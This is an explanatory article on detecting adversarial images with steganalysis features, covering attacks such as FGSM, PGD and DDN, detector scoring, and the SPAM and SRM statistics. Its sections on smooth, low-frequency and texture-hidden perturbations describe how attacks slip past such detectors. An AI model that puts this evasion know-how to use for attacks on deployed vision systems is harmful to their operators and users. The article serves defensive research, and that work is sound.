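# Detecting adversarial images with the statistics of steganalysis

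## Adversarial images, hidden messages and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Here, the inputs are photographs and the models are neural networks that name what a photograph shows. Analysts in the older field of steganalysis have a similar problem, which is to tell whether an ordinary-looking picture carries a hidden message. Hiding a message usually means changing many pixels very slightly, so they have developed statistics about neighbouring pixels that are sensitive to such changes. In 2018 two groups proposed using methods of this kind to detect adversarial images: Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of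 View*.

### How a few grey levels change the answer

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), or as three such numbers if it is in colour. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the adversarial example and the original image. Epsilon is the largest change an attack may make to any one pixel. Many papers divide pixel values by 255, so an epsilon of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale.

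An example with invented numbers shows why small changes can be enough to change a classifier's answer. A linear classifier takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "cat" and one below zero means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a photograph of a cat scores +20. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 3 grey levels and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 3. Each change lowers the total by only 0.003, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 30 to −10 and the classifier labels the cat a dog. If the attacker had instead added or subtracted 3 at random at each pixel, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.3.

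Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has n pixels as input and weights of average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the output by ε·m·n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, gave to a picture, using an ε that matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the Inception v3 network misclassify ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

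### Norms and the attacks that use them

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, and attacks differ in which norm they keep small. L0 counts the changed pixels. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the largest single change, which epsilon limits. In grey levels, the cat's perturbation has an L0 of 10,000, an L1 of 30,000, an L2 of 300 and an L∞ of 3. Changing only 100 pixels by 30 levels each would also give an L2 of 300, but the result would look quite different to anyone studying neighbouring pixels.

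Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Some do as much harm as they can within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Others look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, and these generally change the image much less. An attack is also either untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the label.

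The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the cat example applied to a real network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would make the network more wrong or less, and then moves every pixel by the full epsilon in the harmful direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss. FGSM limits L∞, but its perturbations are large in total because it changes nearly every pixel. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that FGSM with an epsilon of 2 out of 255 halved the accuracy of Inception v3 on ImageNet, and that raising epsilon to 32 reduced accuracy only a little further. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives an error rate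 of roughly 63 to 69% across that range.

Repeating FGSM in small steps works better. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level at a time, recomputed the gradient, and clipped the result to keep every pixel within epsilon of its original value. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM), and Liu and colleagues call it the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), is the same loop restarted from random points inside the permitted range. These methods limit L∞ and still change most of the image, but they distort it less than FGSM does for the same effect. Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon at 16 or below in their later experiments because people see such changes as faint noise, if at all.

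DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that makes slight perturbations, normally by minimising their L2 norm. It treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. Relative to the size of the image, its perturbations were 13 times smaller than FGSM's on one ImageNet network and about 25 times smaller on another.

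The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies until the network gives the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner built versions for L0, L2 and L∞, and the L2 version is the one usually used. Its perturbations are also slight, unless the attacker raises a "confidence" setting that pushes the image further past the decision boundary.

Rony and colleagues designed DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, to match the Carlini-Wagner attack with much less computation. DDN keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image, shrinking the sphere by 5% whenever the current image fools the network and enlarging it by 5% otherwise. It limits the L2 norm of the perturbation and leaves very slight changes. In their experiments it also rounded to whole grey levels at every step, so the output was always a valid 8-bit picture.

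EAD, the elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective. Setting that penalty to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The L1 penalty favours changing few pixels, so the total change is small but some individual pixels change a lot.

Chen and colleagues' measurements on Inception v3 show how much these attacks differ. They altered ImageNet images to make the model assign randomly chosen wrong labels, and averaged the results over the successful attempts. The norms are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the last column converts L∞ to grey levels.

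| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L∞ out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3% | 3,655 | 7.10 | 0.014 | about 4 |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 864 | 2.08 | 0.010 | about 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100% | 232 | 0.71 | 0.030 | about 8 |
| EAD | 100% | 69 | 1.56 | 0.238 | about 61 |

No single column ranks the attacks by subtlety. EAD makes the smallest total change but the largest change to any one pixel. Untargeted attacks can be subtler still. Rony and colleagues report mean L2 norms on ImageNet of 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.36 for DDN. Their Inception v3 inputs had 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or about 268,000 values. FGSM with an epsilon of 8 out of 255 would give such an image an L2 norm of about 16. At a norm of 0.36, an image stored in whole grey levels can differ from the original in at most about 8,500 of those values, or about 3%. FGSM is therefore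 much easier to detect than DDN.

### Steganography and steganalysis

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous so that nobody suspects it is there. The simplest method for images overwrites the lowest bit of chosen pixels with the bits of the message, so a pixel of value 146 either stays at 146 or becomes 147. The original image is called the cover image, and the image containing the message is called the stego image. Modern programs choose pixels where changes are likely to disturb the image least.

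If the analyst had the cover image, they could check for a hidden message by comparing it with the suspect image. Usually they have only the suspect image. Schöttle and colleagues describe the task as deciding whether that image came from the probability distribution of cover images or that of stego images. Nobody can write down either distribution for real photographs, so in practice analysts reduce each image to a list of numbers, called features, and train a classifier on many examples of both kinds. Two such lists are SPAM, with 686 features, and SRM, with 34,671. The same method can be used to detect adversarial images, with clean photographs replacing the covers and attacked photographs replacing the stego images.

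Someone hiding a message tries to make stego images statistically indistinguishable from covers. Schöttle and colleagues point out that someone attacking a classifier instead tries to push the image across a decision boundary. The attacker has no reason to preserve natural-looking statistics unless they also need to evade a detector.

Papers in this area often cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who described the effect in the cat example as a sort of "accidental steganography". They were writing about a linear model, which responds to the signal that best aligns with its weights, even when other signals in the picture are far stronger. Liu and colleagues quote the phrase as though it applied to adversarial attacks in general. The comparison is apt, but the original passage is about what the model responds to and gives no reason to think that the statistics of neighbouring pixels will reveal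 an attack.

### Four ways to score the same detector

A detector usually gives each image a score and flags the image as adversarial if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Accuracy under equal priors is the share of images classified correctly when half of the test images are clean and half are adversarial. It equals the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images the detector doesn't flag.

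The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives scores from 0 to 10 to 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, with these invented results:

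| Flag scores of at least | Clean images flagged | Adversarial images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 30 | 64.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 60 | 77.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 90 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 40 | 98 | 79.0% |

The same detector, tested on the same images, could be reported as having an accuracy of 87.5% (at a threshold of 4), a true positive rate of 60% at 5% false positives (at a threshold of 6), or an AUC of about 0.92. A reader who compared the 87.5% in one paper with the 60% in another would wrongly conclude that one method was far better.

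There is also no formula for converting one figure into the other. If 87.5% is the best accuracy available at any threshold, the true positive rate at 5% false positives cannot exceed 80%, because a higher rate would give a better accuracy. It could be almost anything below that, depending on the scores of the highest-scoring clean images. Schöttle and colleagues use an even stricter convention. They set the threshold at the highest score among their clean training images, so that none of those images raises a false alarm, and report the true positive rate at that threshold.

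Scoring a detector with equal priors overstates how well it will work when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a stream of 100,000 images contains 100 adversarial ones. At the threshold of 6, the invented detector catches 60 of them but also flags 4,995 clean images, so only about one alarm in 84 is real.

### What a detector has to achieve, and against whom

A detector only flags the altered cat image as adversarial, whereas a robust classifier would label it a cat. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sending images that pass the detector straight to the ordinary network and flagged images to a defence that tries to recover the right label.

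Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, puts detection and classification in one framework by treating a detector as a classifier with an extra output, "reject". Such a detector is robust on an image, up to distance ε, if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. An altered image that is accepted and correctly labeled is not an error under this definition, but it lowers the ordinary true positive rate if the test counts every image that an attack program produced, including those where the attack failed.

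Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial images is, in principle, not much easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to find the right label. Anyone with a detector robust up to ε could build from it a classifier robust up to ε/2, but running that classifier would take an impractical amount of computation.

It also matters who the opponent is. In a matched test the detector was trained on the same attack that it is tested on, for instance on FGSM images made from one set of photographs and then on FGSM images made from another. Liu and colleagues assume this situation, and propose that a defender who does not know the attack should run a series of detectors, each trained on one of the common attacks. In a transfer test the detector meets an attack that was absent from its training, as when a detector trained on FGSM has to judge DDN images. (Papers on attacks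 use "transfer" for something else, namely an adversarial image made against one network that also fools another.)

A detector-aware attacker knows the detector and searches for an image that deceives both it and the classifier. Liu and colleagues call this a secondary attack. A "white-box" attack can be a weaker test, because the term means that the attacker has full knowledge of the target, and the target may not include the detector. Schöttle and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box and as the worst case for a defender, but their target is the classifier, and the attack program took no account of the detector. Tramèr's definition of robustness covers every altered image within ε, including those chosen because the detector misses them, so a high score on the images that one attack program produced does not establish robustness in that sense.

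## Why an attack should leave statistical traces: the theory and a first test

In a natural image, the pixels around a given pixel usually predict its value well. An attack program changes pixels to affect the classifier, regardless of whether they still fit their neighbours. The changes should therefore make pixels harder to predict, which a detector can measure with the statistics of steganalysis, without the original image. Each step of this argument holds for common attacks on ordinary photographs, but any of them can fail.

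### From predictable pixels to detectable attacks

Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, counted how often each pair of values occurs in horizontally adjacent pixels across about 10,700 greyscale images. The two values in the common pairs were nearly equal. The spread of the differences between neighbouring pixels hardly depended on brightness, except among very bright pixels.

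The noise in a photograph is also partly predictable. Sensor noise is roughly independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then fills in missing colours, removes some noise and filters the picture. These steps make the noise in neighbouring pixels related. A hidden message adds noise that lacks those relations. The strength of this effect depends on the image's source. Pevný and colleagues note that noisy images, such as scans of photographs, are much harder to analyse than JPEG-compressed ones.

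FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of one derivative, and no term in its formula compares the pixel with its neighbours. The norms that limit an attack don't compare neighbours either. Randomly shuffling a perturbation's pixels would change the differences between neighbours but leave its L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms the same. Steganographers, by contrast, usually assign each pixel a penalty for changing it, which Holub et al. (2014) describe as low in noisy areas or complex texture and high in smooth regions.

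An attack that ignores smoothness need not disturb the relations between neighbouring pixels, because the classifier might happen to be sensitive to smooth changes. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested real attacks using PixelCNN, a neural network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual pixel values gives a likelihood for the whole image. They trained it on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at an epsilon of 8 out of 255. The attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, even though PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

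Song and colleagues turned this into a detector by ranking each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. If 499 of 50,000 training images have a likelihood as low as the new image's or lower, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 1%. Clean test images gave p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Attacked images did not. The difference was clearest for FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes, but it also appeared for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

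Random noise with the same epsilon also lowered the likelihood, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. The argument therefore gives a way to detect disturbed images, whether or not an attack caused the disturbance. A detector built on it could raise false alarms on images that are merely noisy.

### Hiding a message compared with fooling a classifier

Schöttle and colleagues describe steganography and adversarial attacks in the same terms. Someone takes an image from one distribution, P1, and changes individual pixels so that it will be classified as coming from another, P0. For a steganographer, P1 is the distribution of stego images and P0 is the distribution of cover images. For someone attacking a picture of a cat, P1 is the distribution of cat pictures and P0 is the distribution of all other pictures.

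Schöttle and colleagues see the main difference in who determines P1. A steganographer can choose an embedding method that brings the distribution of stego images closer to that of the covers, whereas an attacker has no influence over what pictures of cats and dogs are like. From this, they predict that detection should improve as robust classification gets worse. A larger epsilon lets the attacker push the image further past the decision boundary, which makes it harder for even a robust network to label correctly, but it also takes the image further from what a natural picture should look like.

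The comparison is a little loose, because the altered cat isn't a typical picture of either a cat or a dog, which is why a detector has a chance. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, put it more carefully: a *perfect* adversarial example would be distributed like one of the natural classes. Real ones form a distribution of their own, which the attacker shapes by choosing the attack, much as a steganographer shapes the distribution of stego images. An attacker could even use the steganographer's embedding costs to put the changes where they are hardest to detect. The difference that Schöttle and colleagues describe is therefore about what ordinary attacks aim for, and doesn't limit what an attacker could do.

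Bonnet and colleagues add that embedding is random, since two messages hidden in the same cover will almost surely give different stego images. Steganographers therefore convert their embedding costs into probabilities of changing each pixel, and they need enough changes to carry the message. By contrast, an attack usually gives the same result every time it is run on the same image and network, although PGD with random starting points is an exception. An attacker has no message to carry and can use any set of changes that produces the wrong label, including the least detectable one.

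Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, had already linked attacks on classifiers to digital watermarking, in which an owner adds a faint pattern to an image so that its origin can be verified later. Someone who wants to remove the pattern looks for the smallest change that makes a watermark detector answer "no watermark". Someone attacking a classifier looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues show that the two optimisation problems are identical:

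$$\arg\min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+t) = y^*$$

Here t is the change, d(t) its size, f the classifier or watermark detector, and y* the output the attacker wants. This link let them use defences from one field in the other. Schöttle and colleagues agree about the parallel but argue that *detecting* adversarial examples belongs with steganalysis.

### A predictor that uses eight neighbours

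To test the idea, Schöttle and colleagues took one of the simplest tools in steganalysis. It predicts each pixel from the eight around it, adding half of each of the four side neighbours and subtracting a quarter of each of the four corner neighbours. The difference between the actual and the predicted value is called the residual. The detector's score is a weighted average of the residuals over all n pixels:

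$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i), \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{5+\sigma_i^2}$$

Here x is a pixel's value, x̂ the prediction and σ² the variance of the eight neighbours.

Suppose one pixel in a perfectly flat patch changes by d. The prediction for that pixel is still right, so its residual is d. The change also spoils the predictions for the surrounding pixels, and the residuals become:

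$$\begin{pmatrix} d/4 & -d/2 & d/4 \\ -d/2 & d & -d/2 \\ d/4 & -d/2 & d/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

These add up to d − 2d + d = 0. The same cancellation happens across any image, apart from a few pixels at its four corners, so a plain average of the residuals would be almost useless for detecting changes to the picture, and any signal has to come from the weights.

With d = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the neighbours of the changed pixel are all equal, so σ² is 0 there and the weight is 1/5. Each of the eight surrounding pixels has the changed pixel among its own neighbours, which gives a variance of 7 and a weight of 1/12. The changed pixel adds 8/5 = 1.6 to the weighted sum and the surrounding pixels together take away 8/12 ≈ 0.67, leaving 0.93. With d = 1 the same calculation leaves only about 0.004. For small changes the signal grows with the cube of d. (The constant 5 suits pixel values from 0 to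 255. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the variance would be tiny beside it, the weights would be nearly equal and almost everything would cancel.)

The sign of the change also matters. *Exploring Diffusion-Inspired Pixel Predictors for WS Steganalysis* (Beneš and Böhme, 2024) explains the method that the predictor and weights come from. Analysts designed it to detect messages written over the lowest bits of pixels. Overwriting these bits can only raise even values and lower odd ones. The original formula has an extra factor for the direction in which flipping the lowest bit would move the pixel. In the paper's example, embedding has changed a pixel from 128 to 129, and the neighbours predict 128.2. Flipping the bit would change the value by −1, and the prediction differs from the current value by −0.8, so the product is +0.8. The product would usually be positive for a pixel that embedding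 had lowered, too.

Schöttle and colleagues leave this factor out of their formula, which makes sense because an attack doesn't treat odd and even values differently. But without it, a pixel darkened by 8 on a flat patch contributes −0.93 and cancels one brightened by 8. They also mention a proof that an estimator of this kind is, in a technical sense, the most powerful test for very large images. The proof is for a version adapted to a particular way of embedding messages, so it doesn't guarantee the same for adversarial images.

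### Changes that would leave little trace

Smooth perturbations are the clearest exception to the argument because they leave very small residuals. A wave perturbation produces a residual equal to the wave multiplied by (1 − cos ω₁)(1 − cos ω₂), where ω₁ and ω₂ are the angles through which the wave advances per pixel across and down the image. For a checkerboard, which reverses at every pixel, this factor is 4, so changes of ±8 grey levels leave residuals of ±32. For a wave that repeats every 16 pixels in both directions, the factor is about 0.006, so changes of up to 8 grey levels leave residuals below 0.05 in magnitude.

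Attacks don't normally produce such smooth changes against ordinary networks. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the average frequency content of 1,000 images before and after an attack, and found that the attacked images had more high-frequency content, meaning detail that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. They also blurred attacked CIFAR-10 images heavily and then restored the finer detail step by step. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the finest detail returned, so much of the harm came from the part of the perturbation that a neighbour-based detector measures best. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, the coarser parts already did considerable harm.

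An attacker can also make a perturbation smooth by limiting it to low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) split perturbations of ImageNet pictures into waves of different frequencies and let the attack use only some of them. Attacks limited to the lowest frequencies always did better than attacks limited to the middle, the highest or a random selection. An unrestricted attack did better than all of these against an ordinary network, but networks trained to resist attacks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. With an epsilon of 8 out of 255, PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 samples using only low frequencies, 82% using only high frequencies and 81% without restriction.

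But "low frequency" is relative. One of Sharma and colleagues' settings kept 128 of the 299 frequencies in each direction. The finest wave this allows repeats about every 4.7 pixels, and its factor is still 0.6. They also tried keeping only 32, which would be much harder to detect with this predictor. The drawback for the attacker is that people could see the low-frequency perturbations at an epsilon of 16 out of 255, while unrestricted ones of the same size were imperceptible.

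Very small perturbations are a problem for a different reason. They may well disturb the relations between neighbouring pixels, but by less than those relations vary in natural images anyway. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, found that most detectors did poorly on extremely slight perturbations, and added a second stream to their own detector that looks for signs of an attack in the network's prediction confidence. Rounding limits how slight an attack can be, because a saved picture has only whole grey levels. Bonnet and colleagues point out that rounding partly destroys very weak perturbations, so the image may no longer fool the network. A careful attacker can choose the rounding so that the wrong label survives, but some pixels must still change by at least one level.

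Changes hidden in texture have little effect on the weighted score. Where the neighbouring pixels have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, the variance is 400 and the weight is 1/405, compared with 1/5 on a flat patch, so the same residual counts 1/81 as much. This weighting is sensible if changes are spread evenly, because predictions are poor in texture and at many edges. Beneš and Böhme advise against it when the analyst suspects a program that concentrates its changes in texture.

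### The test on handwritten digits

Schöttle and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used PGD to attack two networks published by Mądry and colleagues. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Those training examples were also made with PGD, using an epsilon of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

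The detector needed no adversarial examples for its own training. None of the clean test images scored above the threshold, which was the highest score among 50,000 clean training images. These are the true positive rates on attacked versions of the 10,000 test images:

| Epsilon (0 to 1) | Grey levels out of 255 | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 13 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
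| 0.10 | about 26 | 0.529 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | about 38 | 0.982 | 0.001 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| 0.30 | about 77 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.40 | 102 | 1.000 | 0.848 |
| 0.50 | about 128 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The prediction held for the ordinary network, and detection improved steeply as epsilon increased. But the changes the detector caught were very large by the standards of attacks on photographs, where an epsilon of 8 or 16 out of 255 is typical, and it detected none of the adversarial images at 13 grey levels.

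Against the adversarially trained network, the detector caught fewer than one attack in twenty at an epsilon of 0.30. Schöttle and colleagues' first checks suggested that these attacks change more pixels uniformly, which keeps the altered pixels closer to what their neighbours predict. Later work on other image collections supports that explanation. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that images made to fool adversarially trained networks have less high-frequency content, and more at low and middle frequencies, than images made to fool ordinary networks, though they still have more high-frequency content than natural images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, likewise describe adversarial training as shifting a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. Adversarial training therefore seems to push attackers towards the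 smooth perturbations that this kind of detector is worst at finding.

Combining the detector with the adversarially trained network still worked well in this test. Schöttle and colleagues passed every image that the detector didn't flag to the classifier, and counted the result for an attacked image as correct if the detector flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly. With the adversarially trained network, accuracy never fell below 96% at any epsilon up to 0.5. The network classified most images with smaller perturbations correctly, and by the time it failed completely, at 0.47, the detector was catching 99.5% of the attacks. With the ordinary network, accuracy dropped to about 50% at its lowest point. The paper also mentions "perfect separation" of clean and adversarial images for the adversarially trained network from an epsilon of 0.31. This presumably refers to the combined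 system, since the detector alone caught only 13.7% of the attacks at 0.33.

Handwritten digits are an easy case for this detector. Most of an MNIST image is uniformly black, so the neighbours predict those pixels perfectly and the weights there are as high as they can be. The images also have little texture to hide a change. Black pixels can only become brighter, so an isolated bright dot on the background always raises the score, and no darkened dot can cancel it. On a mid-grey wall or a blue sky, an attack could move pixels in both directions, and much of the formula's signal would cancel out. Bonnet and colleagues call the detector rudimentary and the images tiny, and Schöttle and colleagues themselves present the experiment as a proof of concept. Liu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet photographs used much larger sets of statistics and trained a classifier to combine them.

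## How the borrowed features are computed: pixel differences and noise residuals

Schöttle and colleagues' detector adds up residuals, so a darkened pixel can cancel a brightened one. The two feature sets that Liu and colleagues took from steganalysis, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) and SRM (spatial rich model), avoid this by counting how often each short sequence of differences or residuals occurs in an image. Darkening or brightening a pixel moves some sequences into different cells of the count, and these moves don't cancel. Both feature sets begin by filtering the image.

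### Filtering out the picture

A high-pass filter keeps rapid variation from pixel to pixel and removes slow variation. The simplest one subtracts from each pixel the value of its right-hand neighbour. Suppose an attack raises one pixel in a patch of sky from 180 to 182. The pixel's value changes by only about 1%, but neighbouring pixels in the patch may differ by just 0 or 1, so a difference of 2 or 3 is unusual there. Pevný and colleagues describe the filtering as raising the signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the hidden message and the noise is the photograph's content.

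Filtering also makes the statistics much more compact. A pair of 8-bit pixels has 65,536 possible combinations, but the difference between them can take only 511 values. Keeping only the difference loses little information, because its spread hardly depends on how bright the pixels are.

Longer filters remove more of the picture. The slides for Kodovský and Fridrich's *Steganalysis in high dimensions* (2011) list a series of them, starting with one that subtracts the average of a pixel's left and right neighbours:

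$$H_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-x_{i,j-1} + 2x_{i,j} - x_{i,j+1}\right)$$

On an evenly shaded surface with pixel values 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112, the simple difference is 3 grey levels everywhere, while this filter gives 0. If an attack adds 2 to the middle pixel, the filter gives −1, 2 and −1 at the three middle pixels. The next filters in the series use four, five or more pixels and also remove shading that curves.

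The disadvantage of a long filter is that a sharp edge affects more of its output. A sudden step in brightness along a row disturbs one simple difference but four values of the five-pixel filter. This may be one reason why no single filter is best. Pevný and colleagues tried several more sophisticated filters, and none was consistently better than the simple difference at detecting hidden messages. They thought the averaging in those filters probably distorted the statistics of the message. SPAM therefore uses only the simple difference, while SRM uses many filters side by side.

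All these filters remove smooth perturbations along with the smooth parts of the picture, so the low-frequency attacks that Sharma and colleagues studied are a problem for SPAM and SRM too.

### SPAM: runs of three differences

Going from left to right along a row, SPAM subtracts from each pixel the one after it. It then takes every run of three consecutive differences, which covers four pixels, and estimates how probable each value of the last difference is, given the two before it:

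$$M_{x,y,z} = P\left(A_{i,j+2} = x \mid A_{i,j+1} = y,\; A_{i,j} = z\right)$$

Here A is the array of differences, i the row and j the column. These are the transition probabilities of a second-order Markov chain, a model in which each value depends only on the previous two. SPAM uses only differences from −3 to 3, which leaves seven possible values for each of x, y and z, and so 7³ = 343 probabilities. Without this limit there would be 511³, or about 133 million, far more than the number of pixels in a typical image.

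An invented row of eight pixels shows what happens when an attack adds 2 to the fifth one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100, 101, 102, 102, **103**, 104, 104, 105 | 100, 101, 102, 102, **105**, 104, 104, 105 |
| Differences | −1, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, 0, −3, 1, 0, −1 |
| Runs of three | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| | (−1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, −3) |
| | (0, −1, −1) | (0, −3, 1) |
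| | (−1, −1, 0) | (−3, 1, 0) |
| | (−1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |

Changing one pixel alters two differences and four of the five runs. Before the attack, the pair of differences (−1, 0) was followed by −1 both times it occurred, so the estimated probability of that transition was 1. After the attack, the pair is followed by another difference only once, and that difference is −3. The estimated probability of moving from (−1, 0) to −1 therefore falls to 0, and that of moving to −3 rises from 0 to 1. In a whole image, each estimate draws on many more runs, so one changed pixel has a tiny effect, and a detector relies on the combined effect of many changes.

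If the attack had added 3 instead of 2, the difference of −3 would have been −4. That is outside SPAM's range, so the three runs containing it would not have been counted in any cell. Large changes can therefore remove runs from the counts as well as move them between cells.

SPAM repeats the calculation in eight directions: left, right, up, down and both ways along each diagonal. These directions lie along four lines through each pixel. A pixel that isn't near the border belongs to four runs along each line, so changing it alters 16 runs, each of which SPAM reads forwards and backwards. Reading a run backwards reverses the order of its differences and flips their signs, so (−1, 0, −3) becomes (3, 0, 1).

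Eight directions with 343 probabilities each would give 2,744 features. Pevný and colleagues reduced this number by assuming that mirroring or flipping a natural image does not change its statistics, and that its orientation, portrait or landscape, matters little. They therefore averaged the four horizontal and vertical sets into one and the four diagonal sets into another, which leaves 2 × 343 = 686 features.

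They chose the range and the length of the runs by experiment. A simpler version uses runs of two differences, which gives 162 features with a range of −4 to 4 and 578 with a range of −8 to 8. The 162-feature version detected hidden messages more accurately, probably because large differences add many features but little information. Runs of three with a range of −3 to 3 were more accurate than either version, even though they need the most features.

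These experiments involved messages that change a pixel by at most one grey level, whereas an attack such as FGSM can change every pixel by 8. A rough calculation shows how this should affect SPAM's features. Suppose each pixel in a smooth part of a grey image moves up or down by 8, independently of its neighbours. Two neighbours move in the same direction half the time, which leaves their difference unchanged. Otherwise the difference changes by 16 and falls outside SPAM's range. Two consecutive differences stay in range only if all three of their pixels move the same way, which happens one time in four. Three consecutive differences need four pixels to move the same way, which happens one time in eight. Only half of the pairs that stay in range are therefore followed by a difference that is also in range, so nearly all the transition probabilities would fall by about half.

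Real gradients at neighbouring pixels are related, so this overstates the effect, but even an effect several times weaker would be easy to detect. DDN, the attack by Rony and colleagues, is much harder to detect. At its average size on ImageNet, it can change only about 3% of an image's colour values. If those changes are spread evenly, they affect at most about 11% of the runs in a colour channel, and mostly move them to a neighbouring cell.

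### SRM: many predictors and coarse counts

Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, took a different approach to choosing filters by joining many submodels into what they call a rich model. Each submodel describes the residuals left by a different way of predicting a pixel. They also used the training examples to guide which submodels go into the detector. Liu and colleagues used the full set of submodels.

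By Liu and colleagues' count there are 45 predictors. The linear ones predict a pixel from a weighted sum of its neighbours. Abdulrahman, Chaumont and colleagues (2016), in *Color Image Steganalysis Based on Steerable Gaussian Filters Bank*, write the residual as the prediction minus the pixel, with both multiplied by a whole number c to avoid fractions:

$$R(x,y) = \hat{I}(x,y) - c\,I(x,y)$$

Here I is the pixel's value and Î predicts c times that value. If the pixel is predicted as the average of its left and right neighbours, c is 2 and the residual is the sum of the neighbours minus twice the pixel's value. This is a high-pass filter with weights 1, −2 and 1. The eight-neighbour predictor that Schöttle and colleagues used is also linear.

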